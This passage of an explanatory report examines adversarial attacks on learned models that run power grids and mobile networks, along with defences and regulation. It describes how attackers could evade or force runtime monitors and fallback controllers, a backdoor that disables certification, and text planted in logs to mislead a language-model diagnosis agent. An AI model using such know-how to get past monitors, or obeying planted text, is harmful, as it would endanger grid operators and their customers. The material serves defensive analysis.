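The repair step separates the rejected readings into a slow trend and faster fluctuations, then shrinks the fluctuations. It sets the amount of shrinkage by finding a similar stretch in the same customer's clean history. If nothing is similar enough, the system instead uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue.

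The table shows how far each forecast was from the one the model made with unaltered inputs. A value of 0 means the two forecasts were identical, and 1 means the forecast was no closer than a flat line at the average would be.

| Data and forecaster | Query attack: before repair | After repair | Generated readings: before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regions, TimesFM | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
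| US regions, TimeLLM | 0.83 | 0.42 | 10.42 | 1.14 |
| Romania, TimesFM | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Romania, TimeLLM | 1.19 | 0.72 | 5.42 | 0.63 |

The largest improvement cut the score by 89%, from 10.42 to 1.14, but the repaired forecast was still slightly worse than a flat line. Repair helped TimesFM much less. Scores for individual customers were far higher before and after repair, perhaps because some customers' use hardly varies. None of the scores measures the repaired forecast against actual demand, so the effect of the remaining error is unknown.

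Repair also worked worst in unusual conditions. With plenty of history from the same season, it removed 61.8% of the distortion in the input and made the forecast noticeably worse in 2.1% of cases. During rare events such as heatwaves, when operators most need a good forecast, it removed 29.4% of the distortion and made the forecast noticeably worse in 9.7% of cases.

Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its settings. Neither attack in the tests used that knowledge. An attacker who used it might alter the slow trend, which the repair step is designed to preserve.

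The last part of the system is a language-model agent that looks for attacks in equipment logs. Over 30 days on a simulated grid, it found 14 of 18 attack periods and wrongly flagged 5 of 180 normal ones. Fixed rules found 11 and wrongly flagged 8. The system discards any alert that cites a nonexistent log line, and a person must approve any action. A real log line can still contain text that an outsider planted, so the operator would also need to hide fields that could hold such text from the agent.

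### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a controller makes one decision a second, or 86,400 a day, and an attacker alters the inputs to ten of them. A detector that catches 95% of altered inputs raises an average of 9.5 real alarms a day. Any false alarms come from the other 86,390 decisions, whose inputs were not altered.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
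|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 1,901 | 9.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 8.6 | 9.5 | 52% |
| 0.001% | 0.9 | 9.5 | 92% |

With a rate of 0.1%, only about one alarm in ten is real. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, one person would spend more than seven hours a day on them. Catching every attack instead of 95% would add only half a real alarm a day.

Test sets with many attacks hide this problem, as they do for intrusion detectors. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, 96.9% of the detector's alarms were real, even though its false-alarm rate was 2.2%, the same as in the first row of the table. That rate is more manageable for the hourly forecasts the detector was built for, where it would mean about one false alarm every two days.

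If false alarms were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to about one false alarm every 12 days. In practice, a storm or a faulty sensor may cause many false alarms at once. An attacker could also get around this rule by spacing out the false inputs.

### Responses that fit the speed of the loop

An operator can also protect the network without relying on an alarm, by permanently limiting how far or how fast a model may change its output. In the earlier example, a false forecast of 8,000 MW left the operator 760 MW short of the true load of 9,000 MW. Suppose a simple estimate from recent demand also gives 9,000 MW, and the operator never accepts a forecast more than 5% below that estimate. The lowest forecast it can use is then 8,550 MW, which with a 3% reserve would leave it about 190 MW short. The limit would require extra generation on days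 when demand really does fall to 8,000 MW, and an attacker who stays within it can still do some harm.

Other responses start after an alarm, and the choice depends mainly on the time available.

| Loop | Time to respond | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Controller of a solar or battery inverter | Milliseconds | Switch to a simple controller that engineers have verified |
| xApp | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Hold the last safe setting briefly, then use a fixed rule |
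| rApp | Minutes to hours | Allow small changes, and ask a person about large ones |
| Day-ahead load forecast | Hours | Use a second forecast, ask a planner, or hold more reserve |

Holding the last setting is fast, but the setting becomes less suitable as conditions change. A cell that was rightly off at 5 a.m. may be needed by 8 a.m. If the alarm came late, the setting may already reflect false data. A fixed rule can respond to new conditions, but its inputs may also be false. A person can use outside evidence, such as a call to a substation, but cannot approve decisions that a controller makes every second. For such a controller, staff can only decide afterwards whether to keep the model off.

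*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes a milder response than switching the model off. Its system, REGUARD, searches for conditions in which a learned controller does worse than standard methods, then derives simple rules for when to trust the controller and when to apply a limited correction. One test case is a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data. REGUARD addresses poor performance rather than attacks, so false measurements might mislead its rules too.

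### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a learned controller with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system gets too close to an unsafe state. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls this kind of design the dominant proposal for safely using learned controllers that must act quickly in mobile networks.

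Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the architecture on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a common type that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power.

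The monitor uses a function h of the system's state x that is negative in every unsafe state. A proof shows that the droop controller can keep the system safe from any state where h is positive. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts the value of h one step ahead if the neural network's next instruction u takes effect. It switches when

predicted h(x, u) − λ ≤ 0,

where λ is the largest possible prediction error. It also switches if the voltage or another quantity could leave its expected range within one step.

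To test the timing, Damare and colleagues used a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have become unsafe. They then searched 100,000 starting states in each of three microgrid layouts for ones where small changes made the neural network act dangerously, and found 19. The network alone broke the voltage limit from all 19, but the voltage stayed safe when the monitor was used.

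The monitor never switched during 100 ordinary ten-second runs in each layout, over 900,000 decisions in total. The runs started from similar conditions, so they are not 900,000 independent tests. The monitor avoids much of the base-rate problem because it checks for danger rather than tampering.

The monitor also appears to have received the true state in every test, because the 19 cases were real starting states of the simulated system. If the true voltage were 496 volts, above the limit of 494.4, and an attacker reported 485, the monitor would not detect the danger and would leave the neural network in control. The proof of safety holds only if the monitor has measurements that the attacker can't change, or can detect false ones.

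These tests ran on an industry-standard real-time simulator, with the neural network on an off-campus computer. Sending data there and back took 4.34 milliseconds, so each instruction arrived one step late. Published trials of fallback on a live grid or mobile network are hard to find, though operators may run unpublished ones.

### When the attacker wants the fallback

Repeated alarms can switch off a useful model. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out that in the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. One false input could therefore disable the neural network for good. Their design can retrain the neural network while the simple controller is in charge and then return control to it. When Damare and colleagues used this design, the neural network regained control after an average of 7 to 19 steps,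 or about 0.02 to 0.06 seconds.

The length of each fallback period strongly affects how much of the time the model is off. If each alarm starts a new ten-minute period, the detector that raises 86 false alarms a day will keep the model off about 45% of the time with no attacker at all, assuming the alarms come at random. An attacker could keep it off permanently by triggering one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. With five-second periods, false alarms would keep the model off only 0.5% of the time, and the attacker would need 17,280 alarms a day, which staff would almost certainly notice. But returning to the model so quickly also gives a continuing attack more chances to mislead it.

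Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can prepare such a shutdown during training. They attacked a system that uses a model's answer only if it is certified to stay the same under small changes to the input, and otherwise turns to a fallback. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes certification fail whenever a trigger appears in the input, even if the model's answer is correct. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of answers the system could certify by up to 95 percentage points, and existing backdoor defences had little or no effect. The tests did not involve telecom or power networks, but an operator that buys a model with a certificate checker would face the same risk.

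How much an attacker gains by forcing a switch to the fallback depends on what the fallback is. In the simplest microgrid layout, the droop controller took 102 milliseconds to settle the voltage, compared with 68 for the neural network, so forcing the switch would achieve little. If the fallback for an energy-saving rApp is to leave every cell on, the attacker only raises the electricity bill. An intrusion detector is harder to replace, because letting all traffic through would let intruders in and blocking everything would cut off customers. Fixed rules that block known attacks would be safer than either, though they would miss new ones.

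## Have such attacks happened, and what must operators do?

All the attacks on learned models described so far were experiments, and it is unclear whether anyone has disrupted a live telecom or power network this way. Official reports on attacks against the energy sector since December 2025 describe intruders who erased data or reprogrammed controllers directly. From 2 December 2027, EU law will require suppliers of some models to protect them against poisoned data and adversarial inputs, but this duty probably does not cover most of the models discussed here.

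### What intruders did in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, attackers in Poland struck wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers used programs that erase data. According to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*, the attacks hit more than 30 renewable energy sites. Electricity and heat supply continued, but operators lost communications and remote control at several sites.

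The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning issued with six other agencies, describes a campaign against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. It lists energy among the targeted sectors. The intruders found controllers that anyone could reach over the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the controllers' programs, then altered or deleted parts of them. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. The intruders also falsified the values on operators' screens.

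At one site, the altered program kept doing its normal work, but new instructions overrode the ones that kept the equipment within safe limits. In a few cases, the campaign disrupted operations and caused financial loss. The attackers targeted network ports used by Modbus and by Siemens controllers, the same kinds of equipment that Sánchez Collado attacked in the laboratory, and they needed neither a surrogate model nor a gradient.

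A second warning, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerns intruders who use AI to write attack scripts. The scripts are disguised as monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The NSA and its partner agencies think the intruders are mainly exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. The agencies say AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write such scripts.

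In that campaign, the attacker uses AI to target an ordinary controller. AI could also make it easier to write code for an attack on a learned model. But many of those attacks also need access to measurements, or traffic data for training a surrogate, which AI help with coding would not provide.

### Why an attack on a model might stay hidden

An operator quickly notices when somebody erases its computers, but if a load forecast is 4% too low one cold evening, it may blame the weather or the model. An investigator would need three records to find out whether false inputs caused the error.

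| Record | What it would show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The input the model received | The values behind the forecast | The operator may have stored only the forecast |
| An independent record of the true values | Whether the input was false | There may be only one sensor or supplier |
| The version of the model in use that day | Whether the false values caused the error | Retraining may have replaced it |

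Even with all three, the investigator would still have to distinguish an attack from a faulty sensor. One clue is whether every error moved the output in the same harmful direction. For the transformer alarm in the first section, three independent random errors would all lower the score one time in eight. With 24 inputs, the chance is about one in 17 million. But real errors are often related, as when one faulty weather station affects every hour of the day, and this makes the clue much weaker.

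Operators and governments may also keep a known attack secret for months. In August 2026, about eight months after the attack, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the Polish campaign, which was already well known, had also hit a second heat and power plant. The investigation lasted more than three months and uncovered a route investigators had not seen before, through a private APN (a closed connection over a mobile network).

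Some US energy companies must report incidents to the Department of Energy, but the reports need not be made public. An operator that mistakes an attack for a bad forecast would not report it.

*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the US had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. But a senior energy official told McDonnell that hackers had probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and were deciding when to attack. The lack of a large outage is therefore weak evidence that nobody has the access these attacks require.

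### When would an attacker bother with the model?

The answer depends mostly on what the attacker can already reach.

| What the attacker can reach | Direct attack | Attack through a model |
|---|---|---|
| An industrial controller | Stop equipment, or disable its alarms | Send false readings that may mislead a diagnosis |
| Control-centre computers | Send switching commands, or erase data | Hide false grid measurements from a learned detector |
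| Shared measurements in a mobile network's controller | Delete or corrupt the data | Make another application switch off cells or miss a jammer |
| A weather supplier's data feed | Cut off the feed, which the operator would notice | Shift a load or wind forecast |
| Ordinary traffic or web requests | Overload a server, or exploit a software flaw | Evade an intrusion detector, or plant a false explanation in logs |

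For an attacker in the first two rows, a direct attack is usually faster and more likely to work. Opening a breaker cuts off power at once, whereas a false load forecast causes a shortage only if the operator lacks reserves and fails to correct the error in time.

Such an attacker might still mislead a model, mainly by trying to hide the attack. The intruders in the FBI warning falsified the values on screens so that staff would not see what was happening. A machine-learning detector that used the same falsified values might miss the problem too, even if the intruders did not know the detector existed.

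The balance is different in the last two rows. Someone who alters a weather feed never enters the operator's network, so the agencies' most urgent advice, to take controllers off the internet, would not stop them. An intruder who sends traffic has to get past the detector before doing anything else, so evasion may be the first step in a conventional attack.

Automation also makes these attacks more useful to attackers. Suppose a planner rejects four out of five badly wrong forecasts, so a false forecast affects the grid one time in five. If software schedules the generators without review, every false forecast affects the grid unless a fixed limit stops it.

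For now, an operator with controllers exposed to the internet should fix those first, because intruders are known to be attacking them. The operator should still test any new automatic system, because the access needed to mislead it may be much easier to get than access to a controller.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK have published advice for operators who add AI to operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US agency that led the work with its Australian counterpart, sets out four principles:

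1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to know.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, what data it needs and what role the supplier will play.
3. Establish clear responsibilities, and test the system before and after it goes into service.
4. Build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

The second principle includes the option of not using AI. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) advises operators to adopt AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. The table gives the main advice on four subjects and, for each, a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

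| Subject | Advice | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Control who can read or change training data, and guard against poisoning. Send data out of the control network instead of giving the AI system lasting access to it | The data sent out may already contain false readings |
| Drift | Record inputs and outputs, compare behaviour with a known good state, and keep validating and updating the model | Each update with recent data gives a poisoner another chance |
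| Human oversight | Involve staff in critical decisions, and train them to check outputs against other sensors | Nobody can approve decisions that a controller makes every second |
| Failsafe operation | Set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and include this in incident plans | An attacker may stay within the thresholds, or trigger the fallback on purpose |

The advice fits slow decisions, such as maintenance and day-ahead planning, better than fast ones. CISA partly acknowledges this problem, warning that problems in a system with direct control can escalate before staff notice. It recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved, and says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments. An operator who followed that advice would not let a fault-diagnosis agent handle any repair that could affect safety.

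The guidance tells operators to plan for adversarial inputs and data poisoning. Its example of how to monitor a maintenance system includes regular AI red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The guidance doesn't specify how much the attacker can alter the inputs, what the attacker knows about the system, or what result counts as a pass. Its fictional business case for a generator sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but no target for performance under attack. An operator could therefore follow the example and still not know how easily someone could mislead the model.

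The whole document is voluntary. It imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

### Which models does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act places its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure or the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The supplier determines the intended purpose. A system meant only to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function.

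The operator's status also matters. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of draft guidelines, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system is high-risk under this heading only if a government has designated its operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local one.

The examples accompanying the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give the clearest indication of which systems the Commission would classify as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

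| Use of AI | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand, with safety functions handled separately | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting imbalances on the grid, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision | Not high-risk |
| Predicting the load on a digital network, or optimising that network | Not high-risk |
| Monitoring a grid's communications solely for cyberattacks | Not high-risk |
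| Warning a control centre that an outage may be coming | Not high-risk |
| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk |

On this reading, the Act's robustness duty would not cover most of the load forecasters, intrusion detectors and cell-management applications in the experiments. The European Commission's reasoning on imbalance forecasts is debatable. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but finds no direct link to harm. A test based on how directly a model causes harm can miss a model that causes serious harm through a planner's decision. In the Swiss simulation, false forecasts led to load shedding, although the simulated operator had few ways to respond.

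A detector of false grid measurements is harder to classify. It supports decisions about grid stability, which suggests it is high-risk, but a supplier might describe it purely as a cybersecurity tool. The draft's examples could change, because it predates the final wording of the 2026 amendment.

### The robustness duty and its dates

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err (evasion). The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement, and the article does not prescribe a particular attack to test against or a minimum score.

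The duty falls mainly on the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. An operator that builds a high-risk system for its own use is also a provider. An operator that buys a system has other duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it and monitoring how it works.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Union gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

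Systems already in use before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system, so a supplier that lawfully sells one grid anomaly detector in November 2027 can sell the same design to other private operators in 2029 without meeting Article 15. Routine retraining on new data probably would not count as a significant design change, even though it can alter how a model responds to an attack.

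### Grid and telecom standards

In most of North America, power companies must follow reliability standards set by NERC. Its cybersecurity standards control access to important computers, changes to their software and the risks from suppliers. These controls can protect a learned model from tampering, as they would any other software. But they apply mainly to systems whose misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A day-ahead load forecast probably falls outside them, because its errors take hours to affect the grid.

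For telecom networks, the O-RAN Alliance's rules for admitting applications mainly concern where an application comes from and what it may access. CISA also refers operators to publications from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. One of these, TS 104 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and another covers the security of the data supply chain. ETSI's specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. CISA warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial control.

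| Rules or advice | Legal force | Testing against adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Requires protection where appropriate, but no particular test |
| NERC cybersecurity standards | Binding on the power companies and systems they cover | General security controls, with no method for attacking a model |
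| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Voluntary | Recommends regular AI red teaming, but sets no pass mark |

The AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, such as the most capable language models. The model's developer must do this testing, but may know nothing about the logs and tools that a network operator later connects to the model.

An operator can still make testing binding through its contracts. CISA recommends that suppliers disclose how their products use AI, report any sign that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. McCann FitzGerald notes that a critical entity can also use its procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules, without revealing its designation. For a load forecaster, the contract could require a test in which the attacker knows the model and its defences and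 can change each temperature by up to 4°F. It could then set limits on the forecast error under attack and the rate of false alarms.
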